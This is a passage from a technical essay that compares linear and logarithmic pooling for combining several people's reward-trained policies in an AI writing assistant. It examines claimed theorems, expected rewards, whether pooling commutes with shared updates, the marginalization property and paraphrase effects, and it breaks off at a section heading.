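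The match between policies and rewards needs more care than Park and colleagues give it. Their Theorem 4.3 assumes that people choose according to a Luce model and that their reward functions share a lower bound. It concludes that pooling the policies gives the policy for the combined rewards, for every $\alpha$. But $e^{r_i(a)}=Z_i\,\pi_i(a)$, where $Z_i$ is person $i$'s normalising constant, so at $\alpha=1$

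$$e^{R_1(a)}=\frac1N\sum_i Z_i\,\pi_i(a).$$

This mixture weights each person by $Z_i$. It is the equal-weight linear pool only in special cases, most naturally when all the $Z_i$ are equal.

They happen to be equal in the writing-assistant example, where each person's exponentials sum to 25. Adding 2 to each of person 1's original rewards multiplies their exponentials by 4 but doesn't change their policy, so the linear pool doesn't change either. However, the log-mean-exp rewards then give a policy of (0.52, 0.16, 0.32), a mixture with weights 0.8 and 0.2.

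The linear pool can differ from the policy that the combined rewards give even when both people's rewards have the same bounds. Suppose person 2's exponentials were 1, 16 and 16, so that both people's rewards run from 0 to 4 on the original scale. The linear pool would be about (0.34, 0.26, 0.40), while the combined rewards would give (0.29, 0.29, 0.41). In the appendix, Park and colleagues write each reward as $\log\pi_i(a)-C_i$ and set every $C_i$ equal, citing a shared upper bound where the theorem has a lower one. Since $C_i=-\log Z_i$, this step assumes equal normalising constants.

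The theorem holds if we shift each person's rewards until the normalising constants match, which changes nobody's policy. The logarithmic pool needs no shift, because the constants cancel. Whether the linear pool optimises the log-mean-exp of people's welfare depends on where we set the zero of each person's reward scale.

Even with the right zero, the log-mean-exp favours unequal rewards for every positive $\alpha$. Park and colleagues say their reward rules satisfy six axioms from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. One is the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours a more equal division of the same total. An action with original rewards of 4 and 0 has the same total as one with rewards of 2 and 2. At $\alpha=1$, the first has exponentials of 16 and 1, which average 8.5, while the second has an average of 4, so the unequal action scores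 higher. The two actions tie at $\alpha=0$, and the equal one scores higher only when $\alpha$ is negative.

### Expected reward under the two pools

In the writing-assistant example, both people do better under the logarithmic pool. On the scale where the gentle critique has zero reward and rewards include the inverse temperature, each person's expected reward is −0.471 under the linear pool and −0.347 under the logarithmic pool. On the original scale, these are 2.32 and 2.50. The difference comes from the gentle critique, which the logarithmic pool produces half the time.

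This ordering can reverse. Consider an example in which a refusal to comment replaces the gentle critique, the rewards for bluntness, praise and refusal are (5, 1, 0) for person 1 and (1, 5, 0) for person 2, and the inverse temperature is unchanged. Both people rank refusal last and give it a probability of 1/35, or 2.9%. The linear pool gives it the same probability, but the logarithmic pool raises it to 1/17, or 5.9%. Each person's expected reward is 2.91 under the linear pool and 2.82 under the logarithmic pool. Multiplying probabilities makes actions people disagree about less likely relative to those they agree about, even when they agree that an action is the worst available.

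This is consistent with the KL result, because the logarithmic pool maximises average reward plus the bonus for randomness, and the mixture can still do better on reward alone. In less symmetrical cases, one person can gain from the logarithmic pool while another loses.

### When can everyone gain from pooling?

Lee and colleagues ask when a group's members would all prefer the pool to their own policies. They assume a finite set of outcomes, each with positive probability. A member gains if their utility, $\log\pi_i$, is higher on average under the pool than under their own policy.

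For the linear pool, they prove an impossibility. With two or more members, distinct policies and positive weights, the pool can't leave every member at least as well off while making at least one better off. The proof starts from an identity for member $i$'s gain under any policy $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log\pi_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[\log\pi_i]=H(\pi_i)-H(q)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_i).$$

When $q$ is the linear pool, the entropy terms in the weighted average of the members' gains sum to a negative number, because a mixture of different policies has more entropy than those policies have on average. The divergence terms lower the total further, so the average gain is negative and at least one member must lose.

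Whether every member can gain from the logarithmic pool depends on the number of outcomes. With two outcomes and two members whose policies differ, no positive weights make one member better off without making the other worse off, because the pool's probability for each outcome lies between theirs. If they favour the same outcome, the member who favours it more strongly gets less of it, and if they favour opposite outcomes, both lose. With three or more outcomes, for any number of members from two up and any weights that are each below one, there are policies for which every member strictly gains.

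Suppose two people both want plain answers 90% of the time. Person 1 wants a joke 9% of the time and a quotation 1% of the time, and person 2 wants the reverse. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives plain answers 93.75% of the time and jokes and quotations about 3.1% each. The linear pool gives plain answers 90% of the time and jokes and quotations 5% each. Answers drawn from a person's own policy have an average log probability of −0.358 under that policy. For both people, this average rises to −0.318 when the answers come from the logarithmic pool and falls to −0.445 when they come from the linear pool.

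The theorem only establishes that such groups exist. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for any group of two or more members, there are non-uniform policies for which someone loses no matter which positive weights the group chooses. In the writing-assistant example, both people lose under either pool, since their own policies would give them 3.52.

The people in the small case gain because the pool is less random than their own policies, and Lee and colleagues' utility does not reward randomness. The gain is real if their policies are random only because they choose imprecisely. But if person 1 actually wants a joke in 9% of replies, their utility should include the entropy bonus, and it becomes $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_i)$. Their own policy maximises this utility, so no pool can improve on it.

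The impossibility for linear pooling also depends on tying each member's utility to their policy. In another construction by Lee and colleagues, each member's policy mostly picks one outcome while the member most values a different one. The logarithmic and linear pools of these policies are both uniform, so each member gains the same amount from either. People who must share one system usually can't fall back on their own policies, so comparing the pools with each other is more useful to them than comparing either pool with their own policies.

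### Reproducing a population's answers

The strongest argument for the mixture comes from a different goal, matching how a population's answers are distributed. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each response to a prompt with the same probability as a chosen reference population. If $\pi_i$ describes how person $i$ would answer, then a randomly drawn member of a population of $N$ people gives answer $a$ with probability $\frac1N\sum_i\pi_i(a)$. This is the linear pool with equal weights, so the pool meets the definition exactly.

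The logarithmic pool can miss this target badly. Suppose 60 people would each answer yes to a survey question with probability 0.99, and 40 would each answer no with probability 0.99. The linear pool gives yes a probability of 59.8%, which is the population's true rate. The logarithmic pool gives yes a probability of about 71%. If each person's probability of giving their more likely answer rose to 0.999, the true rate would hardly change, but the logarithmic pool's probability of yes would rise to about 80%.

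Matching a population is also a response to how developers usually train models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons and treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgement. In an idealised setting, the learned reward favours broadly acceptable replies, which can give bland replies an advantage over distinctive ones that have both strong supporters and strong opponents. A mixture still produces the distinctive replies, in proportion to how many people would give them.

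Work on matching a model's outputs to a distribution of human values is recent, and *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) finds few attempts. An earlier method by Feng and colleagues used a separate model for each community, weighted by the community's share of the population. This relies on each model representing its community accurately, which is hard to test, so *Distributional Alignment* uses data on people's actual values. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) instead estimates a country's spread of answers without any survey responses. It generates several perspectives for each demographic group, predicts a distribution of answers for each perspective, and combines these within and then across groups. Averaging suits both stages if the weights are population shares, because the size-weighted average of the group averages is the population average.

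In all of this work, $\pi_i$ has to describe the answers person $i$ would give. A policy trained to please person $i$ may be different, since someone can enjoy reading a reply they would never write. The developer also has to choose the population in advance, which Sorensen and colleagues list among the approach's limitations. Another limitation is that a faithful mixture reproduces answers in proportion to how many people would give them, so if 2% of people would give dangerous medical advice, the mixture gives it 2% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues add that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

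## Does it matter whether people are pooled before or after a shared update?

A developer sometimes has to change everyone's policy at once, for example when a new guideline discourages some kind of reply. The developer can update each person's policy and then pool them, or pool the policies and then update the pool. The order doesn't affect a logarithmic pool, but it generally does affect a linear one.

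Suppose a guideline in the writing-assistant example halves the probability of the blunt critique, A, relative to the other replies. Person 1's policy changes from (0.64, 0.04, 0.32) to (0.32, 0.04, 0.32), or about (0.471, 0.059, 0.471) when rescaled to sum to 1. Person 2's policy changes from (0.04, 0.64, 0.32) to about (0.020, 0.653, 0.327) after the same rescaling. The pooling rules then give these results:

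| | A (blunt) | B (praise) | C (gentle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, either order | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 |
| Linear pool, pooling first | 0.205 | 0.410 | 0.386 |
| Linear pool, pooling last | 0.245 | 0.356 | 0.399 |
| Plain product, pooling first | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.727 |
| Plain product, pooling last | 0.048 | 0.190 | 0.762 |

The most likely reply under the linear pool is praise if the developer pools first and the gentle critique if the developer pools last.

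### The proof, and where it uses the weights

A shared update multiplies the probability of each action $a$ by a factor $L(a)$ and then rescales. In the original work on beliefs, $L(a)$ is a likelihood, the probability of the new evidence if $a$ is true, so the update is Bayes' rule. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) credits Albert Madansky with the name "externally Bayesian" for a pooling rule that gives the same result whether people are pooled before or after the update.

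After the update, person $i$ has the policy $\pi_i^L(a)=L(a)\,\pi_i(a)/c_i$, where $c_i=\sum_{a'}L(a')\,\pi_i(a')$. Pooling these policies logarithmically gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\prod_i \pi_i^L(a)^{w_i} &= \prod_i\left(\frac{L(a)\,\pi_i(a)}{c_i}\right)^{w_i}\\
&\propto L(a)^{\sum_i w_i}\,\prod_i\pi_i(a)^{w_i}\\
&= L(a)\prod_i\pi_i(a)^{w_i}\;\propto\;L(a)\,\pi_{\log}(a).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line drops the $c_i$ because they don't depend on the action. The third line uses the assumption that the weights sum to 1. If they summed to 2, the update would enter the pool squared.

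The plain product fails because its weights sum to the number of people, so pooling after the update counts the shared evidence once per person. If ten forecasters read the same thermometer, the product counts that as ten separate readings. In the example, a guideline meant to halve the blunt critique quarters it instead.

### Why the linear pool depends on the order

The linear pool is a lottery over people, so we can picture the guideline as a filter that discards half of all blunt critiques and draws another reply to replace each one. Replies from person 1's policy pass the filter 68% of the time ($c_1$), and replies from person 2's policy pass 98% of the time ($c_2$).

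The result depends on what the system does after a rejection. If it tries again with the same person's policy, each person still supplies half of the final replies, as when pooling after the update. If it draws a person again each time, replies from person 2 replace some of person 1's rejected replies. Person 1 then supplies only 0.68/(0.68 + 0.98), or 41%, of the final replies, as when pooling before the update.

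The two orders therefore agree again if we pool last with new weights:

$$w_i'=\frac{w_i\,c_i}{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}.$$

For beliefs, $c_i$ is the probability that expert $i$ gave to the evidence before seeing it. Elkin and Pettigrew attribute this result to Howard Raiffa. They also present a theorem by Madansky, which implies that for two people the orders can agree without new weights only in special cases, such as when both people gave the evidence the same probability. Halving the gentle critique would be such a case, because both people give it 0.32 and so both policies would pass the filter 84% of the time.

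If people have equal standing, the new weights are hard to defend. Person 1's weight drops from 0.50 to 0.41 only because the guideline discourages what they like. They have already lost half of their blunt critiques, and the new weights also give them less say over how often the assistant praises a draft.

Another advantage of pooling last with the original weights is that it accounts for person 1's next choice, since without the blunt critique they would mostly turn to the gentle one. The gentle critique therefore overtakes praise, whereas pooling first keeps praise slightly ahead, as it was before the guideline.

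### Which rules give the same result in either order?

The logarithmic pool is nearly the only such rule, but the exact answer depends on what else we require. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that it is the only one under certain regularity conditions, which *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs* (Faria and Smith, 1997) spells out. The experts' distributions must concern a continuous quantity. Before rescaling, the pooled density at each point must depend only on the experts' densities at that point, through the same formula everywhere. The conditions also exclude dictatorships, which copy one expert.

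Genest and colleagues then let the formula vary from point to point and required only that the space divide into at least four parts of nonzero size. The rules that remain have the form

$$\pi(a)\propto g(a)\prod_i\pi_i(a)^{w_i},$$

where $g$ is any bounded positive function and the weights sum to one but may be negative. With policies, $g$ would be a standing bias of whoever designed the rule. Setting $g$ to 2 for the gentle critique and 1 for the others would raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.67 in the original pool, whatever the two people thought of it. We can exclude such biases by requiring that a policy everyone shares should survive pooling unchanged.

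A system choosing among a few replies, like the writing assistant with its three, doesn't satisfy Genest's continuity condition. Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, gives a theorem that applies to any finite set of three or more possibilities, provided that everyone gives positive probability to at least one possibility in common. Dietrich requires the pool to be uniform when everyone's distribution is uniform, and to change continuously as people's distributions change. The only rules that then commute with every shared update are logarithmic pools with nonnegative weights summing to one.

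This theorem covers updates that rule out some possibilities. If every update had to leave all probabilities positive, as in the older statistical work, other rules would also qualify, with weights that vary with people's distributions in certain systematic ways.

None of these theorems supports the linear pool, whose main axiomatic support is the marginalization property. In general, no non-dictatorial rule both has that property and gives the same result whether people are pooled before or after a shared update.

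### Shared updates to policies

A shared update to a policy need not involve evidence. The simplest case is a new reward term that everyone accepts. If everyone's policy has the same temperature $\beta$, adding $s(a)$ to everyone's reward multiplies every policy by $e^{s(a)/\beta}$. In the example, one point of reward doubles a reply's relative probability, so the guideline is equivalent to subtracting one point from everyone's reward for the blunt critique.

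If people's temperatures differ, a shared reward term no longer multiplies their policies by the same factor. Suppose person 2's inverse temperature were twice person 1's. Taking a point off the blunt critique's reward would halve its relative probability for person 1 and quarter it for person 2. The logarithmic pool would multiply it by the geometric mean of the two factors, about 0.35. A developer could still make the change directly to the pool, but would need to know everyone's temperature.

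Replacing the reference policy is also a shared update if everyone's policy started from the same one. It multiplies the logarithmic pool once by the ratio of the new reference policy to the old one. In theory, a developer who adopts a new base model could apply this ratio to the existing pool instead of retraining a model for each person. This is exact only if training reached its optimum each time and the new reference policy allows no reply that the old one excluded.

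A rule that bans some actions has a factor of zero for those actions and one for the rest. Raising zero or one to any positive power leaves it unchanged, so the weights no longer have to sum to one. Dietrich proves that any positive sum works for such updates, so the plain product also gives the same result in either order. If the guideline bans blunt critiques, the logarithmic pool gives praise 1/3 and the gentle critique 2/3 in either order, and the plain product gives 0.20 and 0.80. The linear pool gives praise 0.52 if the developer pools first and 0.39 if the developer pools last. To make these two results agree, the weights would have to be 0.27 for person 1 and 0.73 for person 2, so person 1 would lose almost half of their influence over the remaining replies if their favourite were banned.

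All of this assumes that the system rescales the remaining probabilities in proportion. A filter could instead rewrite every blunt critique as a gentle one. This resembles imaging, a method of revising beliefs that moves the probability of each excluded possibility to the possibilities most similar to it. Dietrich mentions that one could defend averaging on the grounds that it suits imaging. It does in the example, where the linear pool becomes (0, 0.34, 0.66) in either order, because moving probability from one reply to another commutes with averaging. The logarithmic pool becomes (0, 0.25, 0.75) if the rewriting comes after pooling and about (0, 0.21, 0.79) if it comes before. So a developer who wants the order not to matter has to consider how the system will enforce its rules.

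Shared updates may be more common for policies than for beliefs. Dietrich points out that two people almost never learn exactly the same thing. Even if both see a car arrive, they see it from slightly different angles. But a developer can apply exactly the same guideline to every policy.

### Is the property worth having when people express wants?

For beliefs, the best-known argument is that a group without the property can lose money for certain. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) describes a company board that averages its members' probabilities. Half the members give an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other half reverse these numbers. Everyone considers the two outcomes independent.

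A broker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member puts the chance of this at 5/9, so the board accepts. Then the anvil factory fails. The broker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails as well. The members' average probability for this is 1/2, so the board accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered a second bet that paid if the balloon factory succeeded too, and the board would have lost the same amount. The broker could not have been sure of a profit from any single member, because each would have accepted the second bet offered after one anvil result and refused the one offered after the other.

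The board loses because its probabilities change in a way that violates Bayes' rule. Before the anvil result, the averaged distribution gave balloons a 5/9 chance of success if anvils failed. After anvils failed, averaging the members' updated probabilities gave balloons a 1/2 chance.

This argument does not carry over well to wants. Russell and colleagues assume that the board members all want money and disagree only about facts. They write that updating on evidence "has no natural analogue in aggregating either preferences or full beliefs". Multiplying every policy by the same factor has the same form, but nothing requires people to change their wants that way. Bayes' rule makes two people apply the same factor if they agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. But if they both learn that blunt critiques upset most writers, one might want far fewer of them and the other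 might not care. External Bayesianity doesn't cover that case, although the logarithmic pool still handles it simply, by taking the weighted geometric mean of their factors.

An argument about manipulation carries over better. Faria and Smith cite Raiffa's observation that, when the order matters, people can try to gain influence by insisting that the group pool their opinions before seeing an experiment's result. The same incentive exists in the writing-assistant example. Under the original rewards, person 1 expects a reward of 1.98 if the developer pools first and 2.18 if the developer pools last, while person 2 expects 2.80 and 2.62. They would therefore disagree about when to pool even if they both accepted the guideline.

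The developer could settle the matter by announcing one order in advance and keeping to it. For the linear pool, updating each person first seems fairer, but the developer then has to keep everyone's policy and change each one whenever a guideline changes. With the logarithmic pool, the developer can discard the individual policies and update only the pool. Faria and Smith report Genest's similar point that the members of an externally Bayesian group need not meet again after new data arrive. The logarithmic pool is more convenient in this respect, but that is far from showing that the linear pool is irrational.

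### Should people who anticipated the update gain weight?

The main objection to external Bayesianity is that evidence about the world is also evidence about the experts. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate this with Daniel and Fang, who are equally expert at predicting horse races. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then learn that Sugar won. Daniel's track record is now better than Fang's, so his forecast for today's race should presumably count for more. The logarithmic pool with fixed weights doesn't adjust for this, but the linear pool with rescaled weights does. If Daniel had given Sugar's win a probability of 90% and Fang 10%, equal weights would become 0.9 and 0.1.

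Faria and Smith attribute a similar complaint to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who found it perverse for a group to fix its weights before seeing who forecasts well. They respond by weakening the property. If the experts agree on which variables influence which others, the group can use different weights for different variables and let some weights depend on the observed values of other variables.

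Whether the objection applies to policies depends on why people's judgements count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who rate language models' replies for use in training. Annotators might extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. They might provide evidence, for example about whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive. Or they might have authority over what the system does, as a representative sample of the public, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature". The distinction helps to decide when weights should change, though Coyne doesn't discuss the order of pooling and updating.

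If annotators stand in for the designers' judgement, it makes sense to give some of them less weight. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened out applicants who agreed with them too rarely. If such designers discourage blunt critiques, an annotator who strongly favoured such critiques turns out to have been a poor stand-in, so the designers have a reason to trust that annotator less on other questions too.

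If annotators provide evidence about a fact, the case of Daniel and Fang applies directly. If they provide evidence about what a community wants, each annotator's weight is the share of the community they represent. An event that changes what everyone wants doesn't change those shares. The right distribution afterwards is therefore the average of the updated policies with the old weights, so the linear pool is appropriate, but only if the policies are updated before they are pooled.

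Any authority annotators have comes from who they are, and assigning a low probability to blunt critiques doesn't show better judgement. Person 2 wanted something that the guideline happens to permit, but did not predict the guideline. Nothing in the update justifies reducing person 1's influence, so the reply to the objection is strongest in this case.

Real policies often mix wants with beliefs, which complicates the reply. Suppose the update is a discovery that blunt critiques make many writers abandon their drafts. Person 2 may have avoided blunt critiques because they already suspected this. But person 1 can now take the discovery into account too, and correcting their policy doesn't require reducing their influence over everything else. A reduction would make sense only if the mistake suggested that person 1 would misjudge other replies, and a policy alone doesn't show whether its probabilities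 came from a mistaken belief or a difference in taste.

### When only one person learns something

The plain product does badly with shared evidence, but Dietrich argued in *Bayesian Group Belief* (2008) that multiplication is the right way to combine separate pieces of private evidence. Suppose that everyone starts with the same prior distribution $p$, and that person $i$ privately observes $E_i$ and arrives at $\pi_i$. Suppose also that the observations are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. By Bayes' rule, a group that knew all the observations would have

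$$\pi(H)\propto p(H)\prod_i P(E_i\mid H),\qquad\text{where}\quad P(E_i\mid H)\propto\frac{\pi_i(H)}{p(H)}.$$

Substituting the second expression into the first gives

$$\pi(H)\propto\frac{\prod_i\pi_i(H)}{p(H)^{n-1}}.$$

The formula no longer includes the observations, so jurors could combine what they know by reporting only their probabilities before and after seeing the evidence, without describing it.

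The result depends heavily on the prior. Dietrich considers two people who both end up at 75%. If they started at 50%, the group should be at 90%. If they started at 75%, neither has learned anything that favours either side, so the group should stay there. If they started at 90%, both have seen evidence against the hypothesis, so the group should fall to 50%. No rule that uses only the two final probabilities can give all three answers.

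This is the plain product with the shared reference policy divided out $N-1$ times, except that the prior takes the place of the reference. A developer who combines models that way therefore treats each person's departure from the reference as separate evidence. That is reasonable if, for example, each annotator has checked a reply against a different source, but not if people differ only in taste.

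*A theory of Bayesian groups* shows that no pooling rule can treat both shared and private evidence correctly. For graded evidence, which makes possibilities more or less likely without excluding them, the weights must sum to one if the update is shared, but each weight must equal one if the update is private, so that a single person's evidence affects the group in full.

The logarithmic pool's treatment of private updates is a fault when people report evidence, but it seems right when they report what they want. Suppose there is no guideline, and only person 1 comes to want blunt critiques half as much relative to the other replies. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool multiplies the blunt critique's probability by $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71, and after renormalizing, that probability falls from 0.25 to 0.19. The plain product would apply the full factor of 1/2, as if person 2 had changed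 their mind too.

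## What happens when actions are grouped, split or reworded?

The writing assistant's "gentle critique" is a label for many different replies, so a developer has to decide whether to pool people's probabilities for the label or for the individual replies. This decision doesn't affect how often the assistant gives gentle critiques under the linear pool, but under the logarithmic pool it can turn the gentle critique from the most likely action into the least likely.

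### The marginalization property

A pooling rule has the marginalization property if grouping outcomes and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then grouping. Suppose the developer only wants to know how often the assistant will criticise a draft, whether bluntly or gently. Person 1 gives A and C a total of 0.96, and person 2 gives them 0.36. These average 0.66, which is also the sum of the linear pool's 0.34 for A and 0.32 for C. If $\pi_i(G)$ is person $i$'s total probability for a group of actions $G$, then in general

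$$\sum_{a\in G}\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(a)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(G),$$

because the order of the two sums doesn't matter. The logarithmic pool lacks the property. Pooling the totals gives criticism a probability of 0.79, whereas adding the logarithmic pool's 0.25 and 0.50 gives 0.75.

In 1981 the statistician Kevin McConway proved that, with three or more outcomes, only linear pools with fixed weights have the property. The theorem assumes that the rule accepts every possible combination of distributions, and that it gives an outcome zero probability if everyone does. Dietrich and List explain that we can replace the assumption about zeros with the requirement that pooling preserves any distribution everyone shares.

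The core of the proof is short. We can merge everything inside a group into one outcome and everything outside it into another, so a group's pooled probability can depend only on people's totals for that group. Take three actions, and let the lists $x$ and $y$ hold everyone's probabilities for the first and the second. Then

$$D_1(x)+D_2(y)=D_{12}(x+y),$$

where each $D$ turns a list of people's probabilities into a pooled probability. Setting $y$ to zero shows that $D_1$ and $D_{12}$ are the same function, and setting $x$ to zero shows the same for $D_2$. A single function therefore satisfies $D(x)+D(y)=D(x+y)$. Its values stay between zero and one, so it has to be a weighted sum. With only two actions there is no such equation, because grouping them leaves nothing to pool, and the logarithmic pool has the property trivially.

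Since one function covers every action, each person's weight must be the same for every action. Dietrich and List note that this prevents a group from giving people more weight on the questions they know best. In the writing-assistant example, giving each person 90% of the weight on their own favourite would put A and B at 0.58 each, and those two alone add up to more than one.

Genest (1984) showed in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property* that, without the extra assumption, a rule can also mix in a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and some weights can be negative. For example, with one person and three actions, the rule $(1-\pi(a))/2$ has the property, although it favours the action that person likes least.

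### Splitting the gentle critique into two wordings

Suppose the gentle critique comes in two wordings. Each person still gives a gentle critique 32% of the time, but when they do, person 1 nearly always uses the first wording and person 2 nearly always uses the second.

| | A (blunt) | B (praise) | C, first wording | C, second wording | C in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
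| Person 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Linear pool | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.320 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.326 |

The linear pool still gives C a total of 0.32. The logarithmic pool's total for C falls from 0.50 before the split to 0.326, slightly less than it gives A or B, though neither person has changed their mind about how often to be gentle. The compromise that distinguished the logarithmic pool from the linear one has almost disappeared.

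To see why, let $\pi_i(a\mid G)=\pi_i(a)/\pi_i(G)$ be the share of group $G$ that person $i$ gives to action $a$. Before rescaling, the group's weight in the logarithmic pool is

$$\sum_{a\in G}\prod_i\pi_i(a)^{w_i}=\left(\prod_i\pi_i(G)^{w_i}\right)\left(\sum_{a\in G}\prod_i\pi_i(a\mid G)^{w_i}\right).$$

The first factor is the geometric mean of people's totals, the weight we would get by pooling the group as a single action. The second is the overlap of people's distributions inside the group. Person 1 divides C into shares of 0.9375 and 0.0625, and person 2 reverses them, so the overlap is $2\sqrt{0.9375\times0.0625}$, or about 0.484. This reduces C's unscaled weight from 0.32 to 0.155, while A and B keep their 0.16. On the original reward scale, this changes C's total as much as lowering both people's reward for C by about one point.

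The overlap is one only when everyone divides the group in the same proportions. If the developer splits only C, its total stays the same if and only if people agree on the division. If both people had used the two wordings equally often, each wording would have received 0.25 and C's total would have stayed at 0.50.

When several groups have more than one member, the distortion also disappears if they all have the same overlap, because rescaling removes a common factor. An example adapted from *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) shows this. Person 1 uses headings in half of all replies and includes a joke in half. Person 2 uses headings in 80% and jokes in 60%, and both make the two choices independently. The logarithmic pool puts headings in two-thirds of replies whether we pool all four kinds of reply or only the choice about headings. Their disagreement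 about jokes reduces the weight of replies with and without headings by the same factor.

The linear pool also gives a consistent 65% for headings, but it makes the two choices dependent. A reply with headings is more likely to have come from person 2, who also likes jokes more. Pennock and Wellman use this kind of case to show that averaging can make choices dependent even when everyone agrees they are independent.

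### Paraphrases

A language model can word the same point in a huge number of ways, and small differences in style add up. Suppose a gentle critique involves 50 independent choices between two phrasings, and person 1 prefers one phrasing 60% of the time while person 2 prefers the other 60% of the time. The overlap is about 0.98 for each choice, but $0.98^{50}$, or about 0.36, for all 50. If A and B each had one fixed wording, the logarithmic pool would give the gentle critique a probability of only 0.26. With 200 such choices, it would give less than 0.02. The linear pool would give 0.32 in every case.

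If A and B also had 50 such choices, the overlaps would cancel. The pool therefore lowers the relative probability of a kind of reply only to the extent that people's phrasings of it differ more than their phrasings of the alternatives. Long replies are at a disadvantage because they contain more choices. A stock refusal with one standard wording has an overlap of one, so its probability rises relative to the substantive replies even if nobody likes refusals more than before.

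Whether people's policies would differ in this way depends on how the developer trained them. Suppose everyone's policy started from the same reference policy, and each person's reward depends only on a reply's meaning. Ideal training then keeps the reference policy's proportions among paraphrases, so everyone's policy divides the probability of each meaning among its paraphrases in the same way. The overlap is therefore one, and the logarithmic pool has no distortion however many paraphrases there are.

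The problem arises when people's rewards respond to wording, when their models started from different references, or when training introduced accidental differences. In the first case, the lower probability is justified. If person 1's 0.02 for the second wording reflects their rewards, they rate it almost four points below the first, a gap nearly as large as the one between their ratings of a blunt critique and praise. Each gentle critique the assistant could write would then displease somebody, and a rule that adds rewards should make such replies less likely. If the 0.02 reflects only the habits of the model that person 1 started from, the same reduction benefits nobody.

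### Continuous actions

Some actions vary continuously, such as the length of a reply or the volume of a speaker. A policy is then a probability density, and we pool densities instead of probabilities. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) proves that McConway's theorem still holds for densities.

Changing the units doesn't affect either pool. A comment on *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* shows this for the logarithmic pool. A smooth change of scale multiplies both people's densities by the same factor at each point, so their geometric mean is multiplied by that factor too. The pooled policy is therefore the same whether volume is measured in watts or decibels. Rounding to a grid does change the logarithmic pool, but only slightly if the steps are small, because smooth densities are nearly flat within a narrow interval and so have nearly the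 same shape there.

Ignoring one of several features can matter much more. Suppose two people each choose a reply's length and warmth from standard normal distributions, but person 1 wants long replies to be warm (a correlation of 0.8) and person 2 wants short ones to be warm (−0.8). Their distributions of length are identical, so pooling only those would leave the standard deviation at 1. Pooling both features logarithmically and then ignoring warmth gives length a standard deviation of 0.6. Long replies become rarer because the two people disagree about how warm they should be. The linear pool leaves the distribution of length unchanged.

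### Pooling meanings instead of strings

A developer could avoid the effect of wording by pooling in two stages. They would first add up each person's probabilities for all the paraphrases of a meaning and pool the totals logarithmically. They would then choose a wording for the selected meaning, for example by averaging people's distributions over its paraphrases. In the split example, this gives C its original 0.50 and each of its wordings 0.25.

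Nobody can list every paraphrase of a reply, so the developer would have to estimate the total probability of each meaning, perhaps by sampling replies from each person's policy and sorting them by meaning. This method can miss rare meanings. Person 2 gives a blunt critique only 4% of the time, so a sample of 50 replies would contain two on average and sometimes none. An estimate of zero would remove blunt critiques from the logarithmic pool.

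The developer also has to decide which replies mean the same thing. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg emphasise that a logarithmic pool is defined only relative to a particular list of alternatives. In one of their examples, two people with the same prior each watch 100 separate tosses of a coin, and one sees 70 heads while the other sees 30. If they pool their probabilities for complete sequences of tosses, they recover everything the 200 tosses showed, but if they pool their probabilities for the coin's bias, they get only the opinion that 50 heads in 100 tosses would support.

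For policies, no evidence can settle which list of actions is right, so people can manipulate the result through their choice of list. Someone who dislikes gentle critiques could argue that a gentle critique of the plot and a gentle critique of the prose are different actions. If people divide their gentle critiques between the two differently, listing them separately lowers the pooled probability of being gentle under logarithmic pooling. Dietrich and List defend linear pooling partly because it prevents this kind of manipulation. Under linear pooling, an agenda setter can't change the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions, because that probability depends only on what people think about snow.

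They also give a reason not to demand consistency for every grouping. There is little reason for the group's probability of "snow or wind" to depend only on people's probabilities for that combination. Similarly, nobody needs a consistent policy for "a blunt critique or a sonnet". In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, Dietrich and List drop the assumption that every combination of events matters. Linear pooling is then still the only option for some sets of events, but nonlinear rules also qualify for others. The two-stage rule is similar in that it guarantees consistency when we group wordings into meanings but not when we group meanings together.

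### Does grouping throw away something the pool should use?

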